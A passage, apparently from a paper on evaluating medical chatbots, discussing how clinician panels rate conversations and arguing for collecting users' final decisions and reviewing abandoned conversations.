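| Answers to complete cases | No | Only those that occur with full information | No |
| Real users' conversations | Often | Yes | Rarely |
| Conversations and users' final decisions | Often | Yes | Yes |

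The first column is worded with "often" because a reviewer can see that the model never asked about a symptom, but can't always tell whether the patient had it. Bean and colleagues could compare each conversation with the full scenario, which nobody has for a real patient.

The last column matters a great deal for the Oxford results. A panel would have found a relevant condition in about two thirds of GPT-4o's conversations, while fewer than 34.5% of participants named one at the end. An experienced reviewer might have suspected that a reply mixing good and bad suggestions would cause trouble. *CARE-Bench* describes a similar problem with replies that combine self-care tips, emergency warnings and further questions, so that the reader can't tell what to do first. But reviewers can only guess how a reader will respond. Asking users at the end what they plan to do, and giving the panel their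 answers, would replace the guess with evidence and take little extra work.

The panel also needs to see the conversations that users abandoned. In the study of appointment preparation, Tan and colleagues gave clinicians only completed conversations, although 42% of the conversations they analysed ended early. As they acknowledge, if some people left because the chatbot kept repeating questions or ignored their concerns, the clinicians' ratings would be too favourable.
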